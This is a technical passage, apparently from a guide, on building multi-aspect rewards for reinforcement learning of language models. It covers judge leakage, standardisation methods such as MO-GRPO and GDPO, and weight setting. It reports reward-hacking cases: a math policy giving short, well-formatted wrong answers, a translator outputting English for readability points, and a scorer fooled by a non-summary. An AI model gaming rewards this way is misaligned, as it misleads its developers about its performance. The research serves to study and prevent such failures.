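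For their main model, the researchers left out the detail term (λ = 0). Raising λ to 0.1 brought the padding back even with the relevance term in place. All these results come from automatic evaluation, and human readers might prefer a different balance between detail and relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) safeguards its factuality reward differently, with a reward model for general quality, a format check and a length penalty.

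### Leakage between aspects

Pairing opposed aspects works only if the scorer for one aspect doesn't also measure another. For example, one AI judge, asked to rate a summary's relevance, described it as "somewhat disjointed", which is a coherence problem.

Leakage changes how much each aspect counts in the reward. The polished but partly invented summary B scores 0.98 for fluency and 0.50 for faithfulness. If fluency made up a fifth of the coherence and faithfulness scores, B's faithfulness score would rise to about 0.60, and its lead over the balanced summary A in the plain average would grow from 0.017 to 0.049.

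*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* tests for leakage with CorrGap, the drop in a judge's correlation with human ratings from texts of even quality to texts of uneven quality. To measure unevenness, Li and Chaturvedi convert the human scores to percentiles and calculate how far the score for the aspect being tested is from the average of the others. They split the texts separately at each human score to keep the range of scores similar in both groups, since a difference in range could create a gap by itself. To rule out chance, they compare the result with 1,000 random splits.

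They checked the test on FactScore, a method that splits a summary into single claims and compares each with the source, so style has little chance to affect the score. Its gap for faithfulness was only 5 to 6 points (hundredths of a correlation) and was not statistically significant. When the same three language models judged faithfulness in the ordinary way, by writing out their reasoning and then giving a score, they had significant gaps of 12 to 22 points.

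The proposed correction, DimCheck, edits this reasoning. For each of the other aspects in turn, a language model deletes remarks that concern only that aspect, and the judge then gives a new score based on what is left. Across four datasets, this lowered the average gap by about 2 points for each of three judges and barely changed overall agreement with human raters. On SummEval, the gaps fell from 25–30 points to 22–28, and leakage remained significant for all four aspects. Simply telling the judge to ignore the other aspects slightly increased the gap on SummEval for all three judges.

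DimCheck is therefore a modest improvement that requires several extra model calls per score. The FactScore result suggests that it is better to limit what can affect the score. For example, a developer can check faithfulness claim by claim, or withhold the source from the fluency judge.

### One model for all aspects or separate scorers

Like UniEval, ArmoRM uses a single model for all aspects. Introduced by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, it produces 19 scores at once, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It reads the prompt and response with an 8-billion-parameter language model and calculates every score from the same internal representation. (It also learns how to weight the scores, which belongs to the section on weights.)

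The main risk of using one model to score several aspects is that the scores can share the same errors. He et al. gave UniEval a text that contained no summary, only the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant one. Its average score was 0.905, higher than for the human-written summaries. Coherence and faithfulness scores were about the same as for real summaries, and fluency and relevance scores were higher, so none of the four revealed the problem. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, fell from 0.286 to 0.126. Adding one crude scorer of a different kind can therefore be more useful than asking the same model a fifth question.

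ArmoRM had a similar problem with length, because most of its scores rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average for texts like those in the dataset, but training may produce texts for which the correction is too small or too large.

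Separate scorers are less likely to make the same mistakes, but a weak one can still make the combined reward worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, averaged an overall preference score with scores from a separately trained multi-aspect model. They tested the combination on unfamiliar prompts, using a larger reward model to measure true quality. It performed well in PPO training, but did worse than the preference score alone at picking the best of many responses, which they attribute to the weaker multi-aspect model. Training both scorers on a shared language model improved the results and needed one pass per text instead of two.

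The number of scorers is a poor guide to how much time scoring takes. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, using three small reward models instead of one added roughly 1% to training time, but the single fact-checking scorer of Chen and colleagues originally took two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, with 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

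A shared model is also harder to extend. Jain and colleagues point out that adding an aspect to UniEval requires further training, which might change the existing scores unpredictably. With separate scorers or a prompted judge, the developer can add an aspect without changing the others.

A shared model doesn't guarantee comparable scales either. All of UniEval's scores run from 0 to 1, but the same human-written summaries averaged 0.919 for fluency and 0.781 for relevance. A score of 0.85 would therefore be below average for fluency but above average for relevance.

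### A checklist for each aspect

- **Is it defined?** Two people should be able to apply the definition and mostly agree. In the question-answering study with three reward models, annotators agreed more often about specific kinds of error than about which of two answers was better. The instructions also kept the aspects apart, since annotators checked facts only in passages that had no relevance error.
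- **Is it checkable?** The scorer needs access to whatever the definition refers to, such as the source. A developer can then plant known faults in good texts and see whether the score drops, as He and colleagues did.
- **Can it vary?** If all texts in a GRPO group get the same score on an aspect, it contributes nothing to their advantages. Human ratings of fluency and faithfulness in the SummEval data are mostly near the maximum. An aspect with uniformly high scores is still worth keeping if the texts really are good, because it will start to count if they get worse. If the scorer simply cannot tell good texts from bad ones, it needs replacing.
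- **Does another aspect oppose it?** The developer should write the text that would maximise the scorer alone, run it through the complete reward and compare the result with that of an ordinary good text. If the bad text wins, an aspect is missing or has too little influence.

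## Put the scores on a common scale

GRPO adds up a text's scores and then standardises the total, so an aspect whose scores vary widely between texts affects the total more than one whose scores barely vary, even if both have a weight of 1. Giving every scorer a range of 0 to 1 doesn't prevent this, because the scores of the policy's texts may spread across the whole range on one aspect and stay within a small part of it on another.

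### Spread as a hidden weight

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express an aspect's influence as the correlation between its score and the advantage. Let Ri be the score on aspect i and σi its standard deviation. R is the sum of all the scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that sum. The advantage A is R minus its mean, divided by σ. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Subtracting a constant changes no covariance, so the covariance of Ri with A is its covariance with R, divided by σ.
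2. R contains Ri itself, whose covariance with itself is its variance. The covariance of Ri with R is therefore σi² + Xi, where Xi is the sum of Ri's covariances with the other aspects.
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of A is 1, which leaves only σi to divide by.

Corr(Ri, A) = (σi² + Xi) / (σ · σi)

If the aspects are uncorrelated, Xi is zero and the formula reduces to σi/σ. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for faithfulness and 0.25 for fluency. Then σ is 0.255 (the square root of 0.05² + 0.25²), so the correlation with the advantage is 0.20 for faithfulness and 0.98 for fluency. Training would reinforce fluent texts almost regardless of their faithfulness.

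*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in terms of weights. Adding raw scores is equivalent to standardising them and then weighting each by the standard deviation of its raw scores. In the example, equal weights on the raw scores amount to weights of 1 for faithfulness and 5 for fluency on the standardised scores.

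MO-GRPO standardises each aspect within the group before adding:

A = (R1 − mean of R1)/σ1 + ... + (RK − mean of RK)/σK

Every term now has a standard deviation of 1. If K aspects are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two aspects. Changing a scorer's units, say from 0–1 to 0–100, no longer makes a difference. These formulas assume very large groups, so the correlations will vary by chance in a group of eight. A developer can still estimate them before training by sampling a few hundred groups of outputs from the starting policy and correlating each aspect's scores with the advantage.

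Dr. GRPO, another variant, subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Skipping the division doesn't change the hidden weights, because scaling all the advantages in a group by the same number doesn't change the correlations.

### Translation into easy Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into Japanese. They added two scores together: BLEURT, a trained metric for translation accuracy, and jReadability, which rates how easy a Japanese text is to read. On the test data, the standard deviation of jReadability was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT, depending on the model and the type of text. The plain sum therefore favoured readability.

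With GRPO, the Llama model's average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model was asked to translate a passage into easily readable Japanese and returned a simplified sentence in English. The sentence scored 0.99 for readability, presumably because it contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred this model's translations to the starting model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate standardisation.

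The researchers also trained two of the models to translate into Chinese, using a different readability scorer, TRank. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model to its starting model.

| Target language | Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese | Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese | Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
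| Chinese | Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese | Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

GRPO lowered the BLEURT score in all five cases, though the AI judge rated the translations worse overall only for Llama. MO-GRPO maintained or raised BLEURT in every case. No humans rated the translations, so the size of the gains depends on one AI judge.

The flawed readability scorers also contributed to these failures. GRPO training for Chinese raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. When the researchers added a heavy penalty for non-Chinese text to the readability score, GRPO's share fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty. Fixing the scorer thus removed most of the difference between the methods. Separate standardisation had limited the damage from a bad scorer, which helps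 before anyone has found the fault.

In another test, the researchers calculated each score's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and kept them fixed during training. This also prevented the collapse, though the results were slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. Having a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group.

Some runs did not need the correction. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain GRPO wrote more readable Japanese without losing accuracy. When two scores conflict, giving them equal influence can leave the model almost unchanged. For general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a score for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores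 ended at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers regard staying near the starting model as the right outcome for such a conflict, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained very little.

### GDPO and the size of the total

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardise each aspect in the same way but for a different reason. Suppose a group has two texts and two yes-or-no rewards. If one text earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other text earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO produces advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of texts.)

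Standardising each reward before adding them up gives the two cases different advantages. When the texts differ on one reward, the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, since the tied reward adds nothing. When they differ on both, the advantages double to −1.41 and +1.41. Dr. GRPO also separates the cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1.

Liu and colleagues also argue that separate standardisation preserves differences between texts with equal totals, and *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, extends the argument to continuous scores. This advantage is limited because, within a group, the method is still a weighted sum, with weights of 1/σi, so it treats other pairs of score profiles as equal instead. For example, in a group of four texts, one might earn only the first reward, two only the second, and the last neither. The first three have the same total, but separate standardisation gives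 0.63 to the text with the rarer reward and 0.37 to the other two. A developer who values the rewards equally may not want this difference.

In one of the paper's examples, GDPO gives every text a total advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues expect non-zero advantages. Three texts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO computes non-zero advantages for each reward, but they cancel when added because each text's second score is 1 minus its first.

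GDPO then standardises the summed advantages over the whole batch of prompts. Their mean is already zero, so in practice this only divides them all by one number. Each aspect's share of the influence doesn't change, so the two-to-one ratio in the example stays the same. Without this step, advantages would grow with the number of aspects. The sum of four uncorrelated standardised scores, for example, has a standard deviation of 2. When the researchers left the step out, some runs failed to converge.

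Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GDPO's gains were smaller with the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for correct format.

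GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. The hidden weights alone cannot explain this, since plain GRPO has the same ones. A likely reason is that in groups where only the format varied, the advantages were small compared with those from groups where correctness varied over a range of six points. Plain GRPO enlarges these small advantages when it divides by the standard deviation.

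In mathematics, the two rewards were a correct answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a difficult competition, were:

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

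GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but neither matched the untrained models' accuracy. Both methods made responses shorter, and GDPO lost less accuracy in doing so. On four easier benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO every time for the smallest model, while results for the other two models were mixed. With both methods, the smallest model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped. A common scale does not stop a policy from optimizing the easier reward first. The section on priority compares lower weights with conditions as a remedy.

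Later comparisons found smaller differences. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained code-writing models with seven rewards. Average pass rates for GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points at three smaller model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest, 7 billion parameters. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tested tool use on prompts held out from training. GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO with two and four rewards, but trailed it with three (0.397 against 0.446). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, titles the chapter on GDPO "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". Separate standardisation is therefore worth trying when the rewards' spreads differ a lot, but it may not help.

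### Aspects that hardly vary

Dividing by a standard deviation enlarges small differences, including meaningless ones. Suppose seven of eight summaries score 0.97 for fluency and the last scores 0.96. If each quality is standardised separately, the last summary gets −2.65 for fluency, the same as if it had scored 0.50. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that in GRPO, when one reward in a group of n is lower than the others and the others are equal, it becomes −√(n − 1) however small the gap. At equal weights, even the best possible faithfulness score could only cancel this, because +2.65 is the highest standardised score possible in a group of eight.

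*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO's usual division. The error that noise adds to the update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt. If the reward's standard deviation halves while the noise stays the same, the bound quadruples.

In a tool-use example from Olaleye and colleagues, responses that passed an accuracy check could only get length scores between 0.61 and about 0.76. If all four responses in a group passed, they tied on format, and GDPO stretched the small differences in their length scores to the same standard deviation as the differences in accuracy. The constant that programs add to the denominator to prevent division by zero, often 0.0001, is far too small to prevent this stretching.

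Adding the scores first gives only partial protection. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes AI agents that received a small extra reward on top of the reward for completing a task. When every attempt in a group failed, the task reward was the same for all of them and cancelled out. If only the extra reward varies, its weight cancels out too, because a tenth of the weight also means a tenth of the standard deviation. The researchers tried weights over a tenfold range, and training collapsed with every one. Similarly, when a group of summaries ties on faithfulness, a trivial difference in fluency can determine the whole advantage.

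A developer can avoid much of this by measuring each score's spread over more texts. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-speech model on scores for similarity to a speaker's voice, intelligibility and audio quality. They divided each score by its standard deviation over the whole batch, then set the weights. Audio quality had a larger spread than voice similarity. Without the scaling, audio quality rose faster, and voice similarity more slowly, than when they trained on one score per prompt. With a batch-wide spread, a fluency gap of 0.01 stays small as long as fluency varies more in other groups. If fluency varies little in every group, the developer also needs to set a minimum for the divisor.

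The mean should still come from the group, because a batch mean tends to reward texts simply for answering easy prompts. Olaleye and colleagues tried taking both the mean and the standard deviation from the batch. With two rewards, the weighted training reward averaged 0.965, compared with 0.986 for GDPO.

Another weakness of standard deviations is that one outlier can take most of a group's advantage. Bai and colleagues address this by ordering the scores, compressing large gaps with a logarithm and mapping the result to a bell curve. A small model trained with only this step scored 81.7 on an instruction-following test and 27.5 on creative writing, compared with 78.6 and 24.0 under separate standardisation. The untrained model had scored 30.1 on creative writing, so training still lowered that score. The method also stretches every group to the full scale, so tiny differences remain a problem.

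### Equal influence may be the wrong aim

Standardisation can reduce the relative influence of the more important aspect. Among summaries A, B and C from the first section, faithfulness has the largest standard deviation, at 0.21, compared with 0.17 for coherence and 0.10 for fluency, so dividing by the standard deviation scales faithfulness down the most.

| Summary | Advantage from the plain average | Sum of separately standardised scores |
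|---|---|---|
| A: balanced | +0.27 | −0.12 |
| B: polished but partly invented | +1.07 | +1.23 |
| C: copied from the source | −1.34 | −1.10 |

B's lead over A grows from 0.80 to 1.35, and training would now make the balanced summary less probable. Standardisation removed the hidden weight that had favoured faithfulness here.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is unsuitable when aspects differ in importance or scorers differ in reliability, and suggest weighting the standardised scores. Those weights then apply to standard deviations, which can change during training. With equal weights and standard deviations of 0.05 for fluency and 0.25 for faithfulness, a gain of 0.01 in fluency offsets a loss of 0.05 in faithfulness. If the policy becomes more uniformly fluent and the standard deviation for fluency falls to 0.025, the same gain offsets a loss of 0.10, even though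 the weights haven't changed. Dividing each aspect's scores by a fixed number avoids this drift.

Hu and colleagues keep the raw weighted sum so that the developer's weights still apply. Their method, CorrGRPO, changes only GRPO's denominator, from the standard deviation of the total to the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations between the rewards. Within a group, each reward therefore has the same relative influence as in GRPO, and only the size of the update differs. In coding, CorrGRPO's average pass rates were 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's, and higher than GDPO's at all four model sizes. At least in that experiment, rescaling the update helped more than equalising the rewards.

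### Correlated aspects count more than once

Separate standardisation makes the variances equal but leaves the covariances in place. For standardised scores with equal weights, the formula becomes

Corr(Ri, A) = (1 + sum of i's correlations with the other aspects) / √(K + sum of all correlations between different aspects)

where the sum in the denominator counts each pair twice. Suppose fluency and coherence have a correlation of 0.8, and faithfulness is independent of both. The denominator is √(3 + 1.6), or 2.14. Fluency and coherence then each have a correlation of 0.84 with the advantage, and faithfulness has one of 0.47. If all three were independent, each would have 0.58.

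Whether this is a fault depends on why the scores agree. If a judge's coherence score partly reflects fluency, the reward counts fluency twice. But if the summaries really are better in two separate ways, counting both is correct. Olaleye and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that correlation needs no correction when the weights express the value of the raw scores.

The simplest correction is to lower some of the weights. In the example, weighting fluency and coherence at 0.56 each and faithfulness at 1 gives all three scores a correlation of 0.69 with the advantage.

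Whitening, a more elaborate correction, transforms the standardised scores into uncorrelated ones that stay as close as possible to the originals. It can end up penalising a quality that was meant to be rewarded. Olaleye and colleagues prove that with two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, whitening turns the smaller weight negative once the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, the reward for format counted only when the answer was correct, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the policy received a higher reward for correct answers in the wrong format than in the right one.

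This reversal cannot happen with two equally weighted rewards, but whitening did not reliably help in that case either. When Bai and colleagues added it to their bell-curve method on the small model, instruction following improved from 81.7 to 83.6, but creative writing fell from 27.5 to 21.5. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing or leaving them unwhitened.

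## Set the weights

In a weighted sum, the trade-off between two aspects is the same whatever their scores. If faithfulness is weighted 0.4 and fluency 0.2, a gain of 0.2 on fluency offsets a loss of 0.1 on faithfulness, whether faithfulness falls from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.3 to 0.2.

### What a weight claims

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) shows that in a weighted sum, the gain on aspect r that makes up for losing one unit of aspect j is always wj/wr, and that this ratio depends on the units. The paper criticises the habit of giving the largest weight to the most important aspect in indexes that rank countries on things like sustainability. Suppose that one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP, or 100 euros per person in a country of a million people. An index that switches from total GDP to GDP per person has to change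 the ratio of the weights from 100 million to 100, although nobody has changed their mind about how much species matter.

The exchange rate explains why only a narrow range of weights puts summary A first. Here w is again the weight on faithfulness, and fluency and coherence split the rest equally. The average of their scores, called style here, is 0.80 for the balanced summary A, 0.975 for the partly invented summary B and 0.65 for the copied summary C. The combined reward is w · faithfulness + (1 − w) · style.

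| Weight on faithfulness | Style that offsets a loss of 0.10 in faithfulness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.800 | **0.817** | 0.767 |
| 0.40 | 0.07 | **0.800** | 0.785 | 0.790 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.738 | **0.825** |

Summary B scores 0.30 lower than A on faithfulness and 0.175 higher on style, so A beats B only if a point of faithfulness is worth more than 0.58 points of style (0.175/0.30). Summary C scores 0.20 higher than A on faithfulness and 0.15 lower on style, so A beats C only if a point of faithfulness is worth less than 0.75 points of style (0.15/0.20). These two rates correspond to the limits of about 0.37 and 0.43 given earlier. A developer who considers faithfulness as important as everything else together, and so gives it half the weight, will get C, the copied summary.

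The range can also be empty. If B's faithfulness were 0.60 instead of 0.50, A would need a rate above 0.875 to beat B and below 0.75 to beat C, so no weight would put A first. The developer may reasonably think that a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 is serious while a rise from 0.80 to 1.00 is only a small bonus, but a constant exchange rate cannot express that preference.

Munda and Nardo recommend a different kind of rule for anyone who wants weights to mean importance. It compares texts in pairs, and the text that scores higher on an aspect gets that aspect's full weight, regardless of the size of the lead. A would not win under this rule either. B beats both of the others if faithfulness has less than half the total weight, and C does if it has more than half.

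### Weights set by hand

For weighted sums, Munda and Nardo recommend asking directly about the exchange rate between aspects. The developer imagines two texts that differ on only two aspects and adjusts one score until the two texts seem equally good. Suppose one summary scores 0.80 on both fluency and faithfulness, and another scores 0.70 on faithfulness. If the second would need a fluency of 0.93 to seem just as good, then 0.10 of faithfulness is worth 0.13 of fluency, and faithfulness needs 1.3 times the weight of fluency. If fluency and coherence are worth the same, the weights are 0.30 each for fluency and coherence and 0.39 for faithfulness, which puts A first. With K aspects, the developer makes K − 1 such comparisons.

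The same question is worth asking again at lower scores. If offsetting a drop in faithfulness from 0.50 to 0.40 would take 0.40 of extra fluency, no fixed weight fits the developer's preferences, and the formula needs to change.

The method assumes that scores are exact and that equal steps in a score matter equally. An AI judge's ratings may not meet these assumptions, since an improvement from 2 to 3 could matter far more than one from 4 to 5. Comparing real texts that received the relevant scores is safer than comparing the numbers alone, because the developer can see what a faithfulness score of 0.70 looks like.

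Weights also need rechecking whenever the developer adds a scorer. Adding a fourth equally weighted aspect cuts the share of each of the original three from 33% to 25%. This kind of dilution contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, covered in the section on monitoring.

### Weights fitted to people's choices

Instead of asking about exchange rates, a developer can infer them from choices between whole texts. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduced a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the five ratings. They then searched for the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with one better and one worse response each. Their training reward was

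R = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

Repeating the search with a larger reward model changed the weight on helpfulness to 0.30 but hardly changed the weights on correctness and coherence. The helpfulness weight probably changed because people's ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other barely affects the ranking. A benchmark is also no longer a fair test once it has been used to search for weights, so the developer should search on separate data.

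A more systematic approach is to fit the weights with the preference formula from the first section:

probability that people prefer text 1 = σ(w1·d1 + w2·d2 + ... + wK·dK)

Here dk is text 1's lead on aspect k, and the fitting procedure finds the weights that make people's actual choices most probable.

ArmoRM, the 19-score model by Wang and colleagues, varies its weights by prompt. A small network takes the main model's representation of the prompt as input and produces nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Safety can then have a large weight for prompts that might draw a dangerous answer and a small one for mathematics questions. The researchers trained this network on ten datasets of human and AI preferences while keeping the 19 scores fixed. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, a policy cannot influence them through its response, and all the responses in a GRPO group get the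 same weights.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. That comparison does not show how much the flexible weights contributed. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of network on a reward model for ten safety rules. With the network's weights, the model was right on 86.0% of RewardBench's safety comparisons, and with equal weights it was right on 85.5%.

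Their own method needs no fitting. For each rule, they calculate the entropy of its ratings, which measures how evenly they are spread over the possible values:

Hk = −Σ p(rating) · log p(rating)

A rule's entropy is 0 if it gives every text the same rating and highest if it uses all ratings equally often. The weight of rule k is proportional to exp(−Hk/τ), where Hk is the rule's entropy and τ is set to 2. On two safety datasets and their combination, rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 to −0.96.

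ENCORE judged 88.5% of the safety comparisons correctly, 3 points above equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, the overall gain was 5.4 points.

Weighting the aspects of a summary by the entropy of their ratings is risky, because ratings can be spread out simply because the summaries differ. Suppose a judge gives 90% of summaries a 5 for fluency and the rest a 4, while the faithfulness ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5. ENCORE's formula would give fluency 1.9 times the weight of faithfulness, even if every faithfulness rating were correct. Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but it concerns rules that don't rate better responses any higher than worse ones.

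### Why these weights may not guide a policy well

ArmoRM and ENCORE were both tested on comparisons between existing texts, and neither test involved training a policy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews research on reward models and warns that high accuracy on familiar comparisons doesn't guarantee good results in training.

An aspect on which nearly all texts do well can't explain people's choices between them. The responses in *HelpSteer2* came from stronger models than those in an earlier dataset, and average coherence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 4. Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while correctness's rose from 0.85 to 0.94. People probably cared about coherence as much as before but saw fewer incoherent responses. A low weight on coherence will therefore be too low if the policy trained with it starts to ramble.

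Noisy ratings have a similar effect. According to *Poolwise* (2026), the reliability of a single annotator in the HelpSteer2 data was 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. A noisy rating predicts choices less well, so fitting tends to give it a lower weight. A developer may be right to trust a noisy scorer less, but the resulting weight no longer shows how much readers value the aspect.

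Correlated aspects also cause problems. If fluency and faithfulness rise together in the existing texts, a formula that relies almost entirely on fluency may predict people's choices very well. A policy trained on that formula could then improve fluency without improving faithfulness.

One remedy is to refit the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's texts gives wrong estimates for later versions of the policy. The researchers refitted it at intervals, giving more influence to old comparisons of texts that the current policy was more likely to write. This improved results for summarisation and chatbots. A developer with only a few weights to fit could easily do the same, or could collect new comparisons between the current policy's texts.

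### Sweep the weights and compare the trained policies

A sweep avoids the problem by training a policy with each set of weights and comparing what the policies write. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* includes a small one. The researchers kept the weights at 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness and tried three weights for relevance:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
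|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Relevance is the share of sub-sentences without a relevance error, and factuality is the share of sentences without a factual error. Factuality improved by 0.10 although its weight never changed. The researchers' explanation is that the relevance model penalised background information, so a high relevance weight led the policy to make more mistakes by answering directly instead of drawing on the source passages. This effect would have been hard to predict from the weights.

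The weights are hard to interpret because each score applies to a different unit of text. Each sub-sentence earns +1 or −1 for relevance, each sentence earns +1 or −1 for factuality, and the whole answer gets a single completeness score. At a relevance weight of 0.3, an irrelevant sub-sentence lowers the reward by 0.6 relative to a relevant one, and a false sentence lowers it by 1.0 relative to a true one. One false sentence therefore lowers the reward as much as about 1.7 irrelevant sub-sentences, compared with 1.25 at a relevance weight of 0.4 and 2.5 at 0.2.

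Short trial runs can misrepresent the effect of a weight. In the run with a relevance weight of 0.3, relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness first fell and then recovered. A developer who stopped at step 250 would have thought this setting favoured relevance much more than it did.

Each run in a weight sweep defines the combined reward differently, so the developer cannot use it to compare the resulting policies. The developer has to compare their separate scores, their results on a held-out measure and the texts they generate. In GRPO only the ratios between weights matter, but trying five values for each ratio still takes 25 runs with three aspects and 125 with four.

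*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an alternative to sweeping the weights for developers who have examples of the texts they want. The researchers first combined a preference score with a length penalty and varied one weight to find the possible compromises. They then trained the policy to match the rewards of the example texts instead of maximising the reward. The examples then determine the compromise, and training does not reward the policy for raising any score above theirs.

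### Weights that change during training

Even a well-chosen weight may not suit every stage of training. *APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that some scores give a stronger learning signal than others, some stop improving early, and scores can help or hinder one another.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which fixed weights failed. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They scored its responses from 0 to 1 on accuracy, format and length, and gave each score a weight of 1. Accuracy was 1 for a correct answer, and format was 1 if the reasoning and the answer were in the right tags. Length was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

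Between steps 35 and 40, the policy switched to short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the combined format and length scores rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2.

A calculation shows why that earned more reward. A short wrong answer in the right format earns 2. If a longer attempt at a hard problem earns 3 when it succeeds and nothing when it runs into the limit, it has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. If accuracy counts twice as much as each of the other scores, the longer attempt has to succeed more than half the time, which is still a high success rate for a hard problem.

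#### Simple rules for moving the weights

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, had already tried two rules that recalculate the weights during training. Leaving aside a correction for how often the algorithm samples each score, they are:

- Inverse: the weight is proportional to W/(1 + average score), so low scores get more weight.
- Delta: the weight is proportional to exp(W · recent improvement/T), so the scores that are improving fastest get more weight.

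W is the importance that the developer assigns to the score, and T controls how strongly the weights react. The rules use standardised scores.

Neither rule made much difference on questions that require answers with citations. Across two models and two datasets, the average of fluency, correctness and citation quality ranged from 1.0 points below to 1.5 points above the result with equal weights. The inverse rule did better on a set of eight online shopping tasks, where it beat equal weights by 0.6, 1.6 and 5.7 points on three models.

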